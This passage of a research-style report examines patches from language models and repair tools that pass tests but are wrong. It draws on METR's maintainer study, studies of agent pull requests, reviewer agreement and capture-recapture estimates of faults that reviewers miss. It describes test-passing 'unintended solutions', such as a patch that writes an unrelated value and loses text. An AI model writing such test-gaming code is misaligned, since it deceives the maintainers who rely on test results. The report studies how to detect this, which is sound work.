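A reviewer would normally start by reproducing the crash, then apply the patch and check that the crash is gone. Both patches pass the tests, so the reviewer has to read the changes to tell the patches apart. Patch B fetches `sub` but never uses it, and on every pass through the loop it writes the same unrelated number into a position the loop was never supposed to fill.

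The reviewer can confirm the suspicion by trying an input that the tests don't cover. The original code worked whenever no text was missing, so the patched program should behave the same way in those cases. Patch A does, but patch B loses all the text. A computer can run this comparison on many inputs, but only after the reviewer has decided which parts of the original program's behaviour were correct.

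### METR's study of maintainers

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five language models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. According to the counts for each model, 265 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

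The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They could not run automatic tests or style checks, because METR had restored each project to an old state in which these no longer worked. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook it if a patch lacked tests of its own, which helped the models.

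Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% would give an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

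Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together give the underlying averages. If the tests passed a share A of the models' patches and the maintainers would have merged a share M, then

A − M = 0.349 and A − M/0.68 = 0.242,

so M is about 23% and A about 58%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR's own summary is that about half of the passing patches would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the reviews.

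The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of this variation may come from the reviewers rather than the patches. METR randomly split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, so the results don't show how often maintainers of the same project would agree.

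### Style, function and broken code

A badly written patch can still do what its users want, so only some of these rejections concern unintended solutions. METR asked the maintainers to choose the main reason for each rejection: the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

METR's commentary compares the models but gives no overall totals. More of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

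According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR said that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. Patches that broke other code seem to have been less common. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul, interviewed about the results in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), observed that maintainers rarely gave breaking other code as their reason for rejecting a patch.

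A rough estimate of the base rate b, the share of passing patches that were wrong, assumes that the maintainers rejected every wrong patch and accepted working AI patches as often as human ones. Then 0.68(1 − b) = 0.39, so b is a little over 40%. This is probably too high, because the models' working patches also had more problems with style, but if the maintainers missed some wrong patches, that would have the opposite effect. The differential tests by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, led to an estimate of 11% for three other agents, or about 31% if every undecided patch was wrong.

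The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 15% of the human patches scored below 80%. The unadjusted gap of 23.8 points implies that about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests also scored below 80%. Many of the rejections must therefore have been for more than a misplaced space or a badly chosen name, though a patch could also score poorly because its code needed rewriting.

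METR used the 31 failing patches to check for the opposite error, where tests reject a patch that a maintainer would accept. The patches covered 27 issues, and METR found this error in only one of them. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark suggests the error is much more common, but METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and OpenAI concentrated on tasks that a model often failed.

The maintainers recorded how long each review took, but METR's write-up doesn't include the times. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after feedback. Requesting changes would often lead to a usable patch, but would require a second review.

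METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier and smaller exercise, in which researchers read 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge. Four had passed the human developers' tests, but one of these lacked part of the core function. Four patches are too few to estimate how often this happens. The researchers estimated that these four would need 26 more minutes of work each on average, mostly on tests, documentation and formatting. This is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the maintainers had typically spent on the original tasks. The researchers did not maintain the projects themselves, and their estimate excludes the time needed to find the problems.

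### Why maintainers turn down agents' fixes

METR's maintainers were making hypothetical decisions for pay. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked at real ones. They started from 3,225 bug fixes that four coding agents (Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude) had written or co-written for public projects on GitHub. Maintainers had closed 1,497 of these (46%) without merging them. The researchers drew a random sample of 306 and read the discussion of each to find out why. Grouped slightly differently from the original, their results are:

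| Reason for closing the pull request | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 | 49% |
| Inactive, replaced by another fix or no longer important | 76 | 25% |
| The agent failed or reached a usage limit | 26 | 8% |
| The fix was wrong, incomplete or based on a misunderstanding | 21 | 7% |
| The build or the tests failed | 21 | 7% |
| The maintainers preferred another approach, or the agent chose the wrong repository | 10 | 3% |
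| The fix broke existing behaviour | 1 | 0.3% |

The 46% rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often maintainers catch unintended solutions. Only 22 of the 306 fixes clearly count as unintended solutions, because they were wrong or broke something, and some of those may also have failed a test. If the sample is representative, maintainers visibly caught a wrong fix in about 3% of all 3,225 cases. If the unexplained rejections had the same mix of causes as the explained ones, the figure would be closer to 7%.

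Both numbers are uncertain because the reasons were hard to judge. Two of the researchers labelled the sample independently and disagreed on 93 of the 306, so the third helped settle those. Also, 53 of the pull requests closed automatically after a period of inactivity, and some of them may have contained good fixes that nobody had time to read.

Abujadallah and colleagues measured effort by lines changed and comments written. Fixes that maintainers rejected because of how the agent had implemented them had a median size of 103 changed lines. The median number of comments was 2 for merged fixes and between 1 and 4.5 for rejected ones, depending on the type of reason for rejection. The number of comments is a poor measure of review time, since a reviewer can spend an hour on a change and write a single line. The researchers looked only at why fixes failed, so we can't tell from their data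 how many merged fixes later turned out to be faulty.

### How a wrong patch affects the person reading it

A bad patch might not only waste a reviewer's time but also lead them to a wrong fix. Tao and colleagues tested this with 95 people: 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 workers from an online marketplace, most of them developers. Each tried to fix up to five real bugs. For each bug, they received the name of the faulty method, a better machine-generated patch or a worse one. Both kinds of patch passed the tests. Tao and colleagues decided which patches were better using an earlier survey, in which developers and students had ranked them by acceptability.

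| Help given | Fixes submitted | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 48% | 17.3 minutes |
| Better patch | 116 | 71% | 14.7 minutes |
| Worse patch | 112 | 33% | 16.3 minutes |

After controlling for the bug, the type of participant and their experience, a better patch multiplied the odds of a correct fix by about 3.5. The harm from a worse patch was less certain (p = 0.09). The kind of help did not significantly affect the time taken.

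The advantage came largely from hard bugs. On the hardest bug, 70% of those who saw the better patch submitted a correct fix, and nobody in the other two groups did. On the easiest, whose fix was a simple check for missing data, people who had only the method's name did better than those with either patch.

Experience helped but did not remove the effect. Participants with above-average Java experience were right 60% of the time when given only the method's name and 45% of the time when given a worse patch. None of them knew the programs beforehand, though, and a maintainer might recognise a bad suggestion sooner.

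These percentages don't measure how often participants accepted bad patches, because someone given a worse patch could reject it and still write a wrong fix. Tao and colleagues warned participants that the patches might not work. They doubt that many simply copied them, since copying would have taken seconds and participants given the patches spent about as long as everyone else.

A real repair tool may offer several patches at once. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, told two groups of developers which line was faulty in each of several C programs. For each program, one group also received five machine-made patches to that line, one of them correct. This group did not produce more correct fixes than the other and was no faster, which surprised the researchers.

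### Agreement between readers

The most detailed evidence on recognising a correct patch comes from *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2019), in which the 35 professional developers mentioned earlier judged 189 machine-made patches. A web page showed each patch beside the original developers' fix, with the source code and the failing test. Participants had to say whether the patch and the fix were equivalent, or answer "I don't know".

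The five developers who judged each patch all gave the same answer 62% of the time. Many of the other patches received at least one "don't know". When Le and colleagues ignored those answers, the remaining developers agreed on 155 patches (82%). A majority judged 152 patches incorrect and 35 correct, and two patches had no majority.

Raw agreement can be misleading when most patches are wrong, because two people who answered "incorrect" nearly every time would usually agree without reading anything. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

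κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two readers each called 80% of patches incorrect and 20% correct at random, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The average kappa in this study was 0.69. With that mix of answers, it would correspond to agreement on about 90% of patches, which is good but leaves room for mistakes.

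A patch for a stopwatch class shows why readers disagree. In the original program, stopping a paused watch overwrote the time at which the user had paused it. The two fixes add different conditions:

```java
// Developers' fix
if (this.runningState == STATE_RUNNING)
  stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();

// Machine-made patch
if (-1 == stopTime)
  stopTime = System.currentTimeMillis();
```

The developers' version records a new time only if the watch is running. The machine-made version records one only if `stopTime` is still −1, presumably meaning that nothing has set it. The two behave the same as long as pausing is the only other action that sets `stopTime`. If another method, say one for lap times, stores a value there while the watch runs, the machine-made version will keep that old time when the user presses stop. A reviewer has to read the rest of the class to find out whether such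 a method exists. The researchers who first labelled this patch called it correct, but the independent developers called it incorrect.

Each developer in Le and colleagues' study agreed to spend up to an hour judging 27 patches, or a little over two minutes per patch. Five developers judged each of the 189 patches, so the reviews took at most 35 hours in total, or about 11 minutes of developers' time per patch. Participants took longer over the patches on which they disagreed.

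A second look corrected some of the errors. Le and colleagues asked 11 participants who had disagreed with the majority on a patch to look at it again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of those changed their answer to match the majority's.

### How often readers accept wrong patches

Assuming the majority verdict is correct, these counts also give an error rate for individual developers. For 20 of the 152 incorrect patches, one or two of the five developers judged the patch correct. That makes 20 to 40 wrong acceptances in about 760 judgements, or 3% to 5%. By the same calculation, developers wrongly rejected correct patches 7% to 14% of the time.

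Le and colleagues also compared the majority's verdicts with those of the repair researchers who had originally labelled the patches. The researchers had called 10 of the 152 incorrect patches correct, left 9 undecided, and wrongly rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Keeping only the 43 patches they called correct would have raised the share of correct patches from 19% to 77%, but 10 of the 43 would still have been wrong. Careful reading therefore multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 14, compared with 3.5 for the best classifier that Williams and colleagues tested, although the two sets of patches differ.

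Le and colleagues ran two test generators on the same patches, using the human fix as the oracle. The two generators together exposed 51 of the 152 incorrect patches, about a third. The researchers had wrongly accepted only one of these 51 and had left three others undecided. Running such tests before anyone reads the patches would save some reading, but here it would have prevented few of the readers' mistakes.

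The random tests based on human fixes, described earlier, give another estimate. Ye (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, reports that these tests exposed 10 patches that the researchers who published them had wrongly classed as correct. This is a minimum, because the tests don't catch every wrong patch.

| Who judged the patches | Standard of correctness | Wrong patches accepted |
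|---|---|---|
| Single developers (Le and colleagues) | Majority of five developers | 3% to 5% of judgements |
| Repair researchers (Le and colleagues) | Majority of five developers | 10 of 152 (7%) |
| Repair researchers (Ye) | Random tests based on the human fix | At least 10 of 391 (3%) |

These rates are low, but they come from unusually easy conditions. The readers could compare every patch with a fix known to be right, which a maintainer with an open bug cannot do. Most of the patches were also small, and they came from older repair tools whose mistakes were often crude. Reviewers of a language model's patch may face a longer change that looks much more like competent human work. However, the readers' task was harder in that they had not worked on the programs, and some of the developers had only a year or two of experience.

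METR's study rightly uses maintainers as reviewers for this question, but their decisions are its only measure of a good patch. It therefore can't show how many of the roughly 100 passing AI patches they accepted were wrong. Finding out would require testing those patches further, or merging them and recording which ones later needed correcting.

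## Adding up the cost and estimating what is missed

The survival formula gives the share of unintended solutions that get past several checks run in a row. It assumes that each check's catch rate is the same whether or not earlier checks have already removed some of them.

### A budget for 1,000 plausible patches

Suppose traditional repair tools produce 1,000 plausible patches, and 84% of them are wrong, the base rate that Williams and colleagues measured. That gives 840 wrong patches and 160 correct ones. A team runs LLM4PatchCorrect first (catch rate 87%, loss rate 55%), then Invalidator (catch rate 35%, loss rate 8%), and a developer reads the patches that remain. Assume that the developer catches 90% of wrong patches, rejects 10% of correct ones and spends ten minutes on each patch. The developer's figures have to be assumptions because the studies of readers described earlier either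 supplied a human fix to compare against or had no independent measure of which patches were wrong.

The starting odds of a correct patch are 160/840, or 0.19. The classifiers multiply them by 0.45/0.13 and 0.92/0.65, and the reader by 0.90/0.10. The final odds are 8.4 to 1, so 89% of the accepted patches are correct. The last two rows of the table replace one assumption, which turns out to matter:

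| Stage | Wrong patches left | Correct patches left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 840 | 160 | 16% |
| After LLM4PatchCorrect | 109 | 72 | 40% |
| After Invalidator, if the two miss independently | 71 | 66 | 48% |
| Then after the reader | 7 | 60 | 89% |
| After Invalidator, if it catches nothing new | 109 | 66 | 38% |
| Then after the reader | 11 | 60 | 85% |

LLM4PatchCorrect would take 2.3 hours of machine time to check all 1,000 patches, and Invalidator would then take 9.4 hours to check the 181 that remain. If Invalidator ran first, it would need 52 hours to check all 1,000. After both tools had run, the developer would read for 23 hours in the independent case, or 29 hours in the other.

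Without any classifier, the same developer would read for 167 hours and accept 144 correct patches and 84 wrong ones. The classifiers therefore save about 140 hours and prevent more than 70 wrong acceptances, but the team loses 84 correct patches. Some of those duplicate another fix for the same bug, so fewer than 84 bugs would go unrepaired. Developers may not be willing to read every patch. Williams and colleagues cite a finding that roughly a fifth of software engineers would review up to ten patches per bug, and their larger set averages nine per bug.

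Assuming independence is probably too optimistic. Williams and colleagues compared which patches each tool judged correctly and found that the learned tools also caught the overwhelming majority of the wrong patches that the two dynamic tools caught. If Invalidator caught only wrong patches that LLM4PatchCorrect had already rejected, it would add only false alarms, as in the last two rows.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because LLM4PatchCorrect catches 87% of all wrong patches and so would catch about 87% of those Invalidator catches even if the tools were independent. The finding also concerns the dynamic and learned tools as groups, not these two tools alone. Still, it makes it unlikely that Invalidator mainly catches what LLM4PatchCorrect misses, so between 71 and 109 wrong patches are likely to reach the reader. The upper end seems more plausible to the extent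 that patches closely resembling real fixes are hard for every tool to catch.

The tools differ more usefully on correct patches. The dynamic pair accepted 51 that both learned tools rejected, while the learned pair accepted only two that both dynamic tools rejected. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds. But if the team let Invalidator overrule LLM4PatchCorrect's rejections, the team would keep about 150 of the 160 correct patches and at least 546 of the 840 wrong ones, and would still have to read most of the patches.

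### How much the reader matters

The next table varies three assumptions about the reader (speed, catch rate and hourly cost) and keeps the loss rate at 10%. Each range runs from the independent case to the case where Invalidator catches nothing new.

| Assumed reader | Wrong patches accepted | Share correct | Cost at $50 an hour | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, catches 70% | 21 to 33 | 74% to 65% | $230 to $290 | $690 to $880 |
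| 10 minutes, catches 90% | 7 to 11 | 89% to 85% | $1,140 to $1,460 | $3,430 to $4,390 |
| 60 minutes, catches 97% | 2 to 3 | 97% to 95% | $6,860 to $8,770 | $20,600 to $26,300 |

At $100 an hour, spending an hour per patch instead of ten minutes costs about $2,000 for each extra wrong patch caught. That is worth it for a payment system but not for a chart with a misplaced label. The reader's catch rate may also be lower on these patches than on plausible patches in general, since the classifiers have already removed the easiest ones to recognise.

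The base rate of wrong patches matters more than any of this. Suppose that only 20% of 1,000 plausible patches are wrong, close to the share of coding agents' patches that the strengthened SWE-bench tests rejected, and that LLM4PatchCorrect performs as it did on patches from a language model, catching 77% of the wrong ones and wrongly rejecting 63% of the correct ones. It would remove 154 wrong patches and 504 correct ones. The share of correct patches would rise from 80% to 87%, but a team with patches this good would do better to skip the classifier and have people review every patch.

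### Kinds of unintended solution that get through

Average catch rates hide large differences between kinds of fault. The table below is based on the checks in earlier sections. Its last column is a judgement about where each kind usually gets caught, not a measured rate.

| Kind | Checks that can catch it | What tends to get past them | Where it usually gets caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or hard-coded behaviour | Held-out tests, a language model reading the code | Shortcuts that work on every case resembling the tests | Automatic checks |
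| Vacuous statement | Search for contradictory assumptions, vacuity detection | Contradictions that take real mathematics to find | Automatic checks |
| Arithmetic convention, such as subtraction that stops at zero | Static checkers, small counterexamples | Patterns that nobody has written a checker for | Automatic checks, with many false alarms |
| Subtly weaker statement | Mutation, a language model comparing the statement with its source | Errors in the source itself | Only an expert |
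| Unstated requirement | Comparison with a reference program, where one exists | Anything that the code, tests and contract all omit | Nothing reliable |
| Checker fault | Replay in a clean process, a second kernel | A fault that both kernels share | Automatic checks for known faults, nothing reliable for shared unknown ones |

A computer can search for the faults in the first three rows because the evidence is in the program or the statement. Recognising a weaker statement requires someone to compare it with what its author meant, and the written source may not be enough to establish that. Erdős problem 75 needed outside experts because Erdős had misstated it himself. The later recheck of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* showed that experts also miss faults.

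An unstated requirement is harder still, because there may be no fact about what was required, as with many of the patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided. Someone can ask the maintainers, but they may not have thought about it.

### Faults that nobody noticed

This report has so far described only exploits that somebody noticed. In a table of results, an unintended solution that gets past every check looks the same as a correct one. Readers spotted DeepSeek's bad proofs because the paper printed two of them. If the model's only bad proof had been the four-hundredth in a download, it might still count as a success.

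Lists of known faults also reflect how people looked for them. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tests AI reviewers on flaws from one organisation. The flaws came from bug bounties, staged attacks and the organisation's own engineers, and each source tends to turn up certain classes of flaw. One set contains only 40 faulty code changes, so a single extra catch moves the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, and reports in its subtitle that they are different. A catch rate measured on bugs that maintainers fixed may therefore poorly predict the rate for other bugs.

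According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a report that lists only confirmed vulnerabilities also leaves out the failed searches, the removal of duplicates and the maintainers' time. The paper recommends reporting more figures, including the number of raw candidates, the number accepted, the hours of review and the cost of failed runs. With the same figures for unintended solutions, one could calculate a real budget instead of one based on an assumed reader.

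A team can estimate what reviewers miss by planting known faults among the solutions they check. Briand, El Emam and colleagues credit Harlan Mills with introducing this method to software testing, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. Suppose a team hides 50 wrong patches in a batch, and a reader catches 40 of them along with 20 wrong patches that nobody planted. The reader caught 80% of the planted patches. If the rate is the same for the unplanted ones, the batch contained 20/0.8 = 25 of them, and the reader missed five.

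The estimate depends on how closely the planted faults match natural ones. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted faults are much easier to find. If the catch rate on natural faults were 40%, the same 20 catches would mean the batch had 50 wrong patches, 30 of which were missed.

The share of faults a reviewer catches also depends on how many are planted in each file. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) gave language models files with a set number of known vulnerabilities. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of them when there was one per file, 55% when there were three and 39% when there were nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. These are older models, but the result suggests that a catch rate measured on files with one fault shouldn't be applied to files with many.

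Researchers can avoid artificial faults by using code changes that introduced real bugs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) does this with 265 buggy changes. Its main measure is the share of changes in which an AI reviewer reports the known bug. It also measures how often the reviewer's first finding is the right one, since some developers read no further, and how many findings a developer has to read in total. This gives both a catch rate and a reading load for the same check, which many of the earlier studies lack. However, the sample again includes only bugs that somebody found.

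### Estimating the rest from two reviewers

In the other method, which needs no planted faults, two reviewers check the same solutions separately, and the overlap between their findings indicates how much both have missed. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark.

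Suppose there are N faults. The first reviewer finds a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. If they work independently, they find about n₁ = Np₁ and n₂ = Np₂ faults, and the number found by both is about m = Np₁p₂. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

Le and colleagues' study of 189 patches, described earlier, provides real data for testing this method. A majority of five developers judged 152 of the patches incorrect. The researchers who first labelled the patches had caught 133 of those, and two test generators together had caught 51, including 47 that the researchers had also caught. If we treat the generators as the second reviewer, the formula gives 133 × 51/47, or about 144 incorrect patches. The researchers and generators together caught 137, so the estimate implies that they missed about seven, but they actually missed 15.

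The estimated total was only 5% too low, but the number of unintended solutions missed was twice the estimate. A team deciding whether to keep looking needs to know how many were missed.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Both reviewers see the same solutions, and nobody fixes anything in between.
- They don't influence each other.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the faults, although one reviewer may be better than the other.
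- Every reported fault is real, and somebody can tell when two reports describe the same one.

The third assumption causes the most trouble. If there are 20 obvious faults, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time, then each reviewer finds 18 obvious faults and 2 subtle ones on average. Both reviewers find about 16.2 of the same obvious faults and 0.2 of the same subtle ones, so the estimate is 20 × 20/16.4, or 24.4 faults in total. Together they find 23.6, which suggests that less than one fault remains, when the true number is 16.4. Faults that neither reviewer could find don't affect the estimate, so it would leave out most of the unstated requirements in the earlier table.

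Software inspectors face the same problem. Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture on inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They combined the inspectors' results into simulated teams of different sizes and compared each estimate with the known number of faults. The estimates were usually too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, versions that let some faults be harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. For the NASA documents, the "known" faults were those that had surfaced later in development, so the real shortfall may have been larger.

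Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in the later paper *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute the low estimates to broken assumptions, and propose a correction based on experience. Briand, El Emam and Freimut, in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, worried more about occasional extreme errors, since a user can't tell which estimates are the bad ones. They chose case by case between capture-recapture and the detection profile method, which ranks faults by how many inspectors found them, fits a falling curve and extends it to faults that nobody found. This avoided the extreme errors in their data.

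Companies have used these estimates. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, say the method was first applied to inspections in 1992. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, list uses at Bell Labs and in telecommunications projects, and a use of the curve-fitting method at a German insurance company. At Bell Labs nobody knew the true number of faults, so the researchers asked the inspectors, who found the estimates plausible. That is weak support, because inspectors who had overlooked a whole class of fault would also have found a low estimate plausible. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applied the method to batches of bug reports from outside testers to predict the total number of bugs.

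El Emam and Laitenberger also argue that an imperfect estimate is useful in practice. They cite a review in which inspections found only 57% of faults on average, and a Hewlett-Packard survey in which over half the respondents had never reinspected anything. In their simulations of two inspectors, using the best estimator to decide whether to reinspect led to better decisions than never reinspecting. That estimator, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, is a small variation on the formula above, and it still works when the reviewers find no faults in common. It also gives 144 for Le and colleagues' patches.

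A count of remaining bugs doesn't measure how often users will encounter them. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates the chance that the next encounter between a user and a bug involves a bug not yet seen. The estimate is the number of bugs seen exactly once in n recorded encounters, divided by n. If bug i accounts for a share pᵢ of encounters, the true chance averages Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ and the estimate averages Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is never smaller. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%.

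Unlike the basic two-reviewer formula, this method allows for some bugs being much rarer than others. Its estimates are too high on average, but a single estimate can be too low. It also requires somebody to recognise each bug when it occurs. That is reasonable for a crash, but a user may never notice that a program has returned a slightly wrong number.

### The argument from undecidability

Some researchers think no amount of checking will solve the problem. In an April 2026 conference paper, *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, Omar Al-Bataineh argues that overfitting is "not just a nuisance but a fundamental consequence of undecidability". A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

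Al-Bataineh defines a correct patch as one that makes the program meet its specification on every possible input. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a patch is correct. Al-Bataineh concludes that every test suite, static analysis or learned classifier gives only a partial guarantee, and that overfitting patches are therefore unavoidable in general.

The last step doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong. A checker could still accept a patch only when it has a proof that the patch meets the specification, and reject everything else. It would reject some good patches but accept none that violate the specification. Proof assistants work this way, apart from faults in the checker. Undecidability means a general checker must fail on some patches, but it could fail by rejecting many good ones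 instead of accepting bad ones.

Overfitting also occurs where correctness is easy to decide. The median function described earlier has only 13 cases to check, yet GenProg produced a wrong patch because its six tests left out the cases that mattered. If a finite set of tests doesn't cover every input, somebody can write a program that passes them all and fails elsewhere, and showing this doesn't require a theorem about undecidability. Overfitting comes from missing information about what the program should do, and the argument in Al-Bataineh's abstract does depend on full specifications being unavailable.

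His own example illustrates the difference. Slightly condensed, it is:

```c
int P(int input) {
  if (input <= 0) return 0;      // Fault A: should reject the input
  int n = input;
  while (n > 1) {                // Fault B: may never finish
    if (n % 2 == 0) n = n / 2;
    else n = 3 * n + 1;
  }
  return 1;
}
```

The tests require P(4) to return 1 and P(−5) to return 0. Al-Bataineh attributes fault A to undecidable correctness, but the faulty line contains no loop, and anyone who knew the intended behaviour could check it at once. The second test is wrong because it requires the behaviour that the comment describes as a fault.

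For fault B, an automatic prover could not determine whether the loop always ends. But an ordinary `int` has about four billion possible values, so a computer could run the loop on every input and stop each run if n repeated a value. Al-Bataineh lists finite sets of inputs among the cases where overfitting can be eliminated. The loop would be much harder to check if n could grow without limit.

We can still draw the more modest conclusion that, without a complete specification, no general method will remove every overfitting patch while keeping every good one. Al-Bataineh says that repair tools are still useful and that overfitting can be reduced. He also points out that when a program has several faults, one can hide another. A test that starts failing after a repair may have exposed an old fault or detected a new one, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Similarly, an overly strict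 rule in the blockchain specification described earlier hid two weaker ones.

None of this shows that overfitting is serious in practice. The theorem applies equally to a tool whose patches are wrong 84% of the time and to one whose patches are wrong once in a million, and it doesn't cover review time or harm. Al-Bataineh proposes measuring risk as the proportion of possible inputs that remain unverified. For a function of one 64-bit number, a million tests leave almost all inputs unverified whether the patch is right or wrong, so this measure would separate proved patches from unproved ones but not correct ones from incorrect ones. An estimate weighted by how often users encounter each bug would better reflect the consequences.

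### The case that overfitting is minor

The best published evidence for the relaxed view is the count by Petke and colleagues described earlier, a median of two patches per tool and bug. Williams and colleagues add some support with their finding that, for more than half of the bugs with at least one correct patch, reading three patches at random is enough for an 85% chance of finding a correct one. The tools correctly patched 39 of these 45 bugs within an hour and took another seven hours to patch the other six, so stopping them after an hour loses few fixes and leaves developers fewer patches to read.

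This is evidence that inspecting patches takes little effort for traditional repair tools on well-studied Java bugs. It doesn't cover the longer patches that language models now write, for which *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) re-examines overfitting. Petke and colleagues also didn't study whether the gap in the tests is easy to close. The usual evidence that it is comes from anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, but these were told by people who had noticed an exploit, and in the jumping task, fixing the first exploit led directly to another.

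The two positions are compatible because Al-Bataineh addresses whether any method can remove all overfitting patches, while Petke and colleagues counted how many patches a developer has to read. A developer could read two patches in ten minutes, pick the better one, and still have no way of knowing about a requirement that nobody wrote down.
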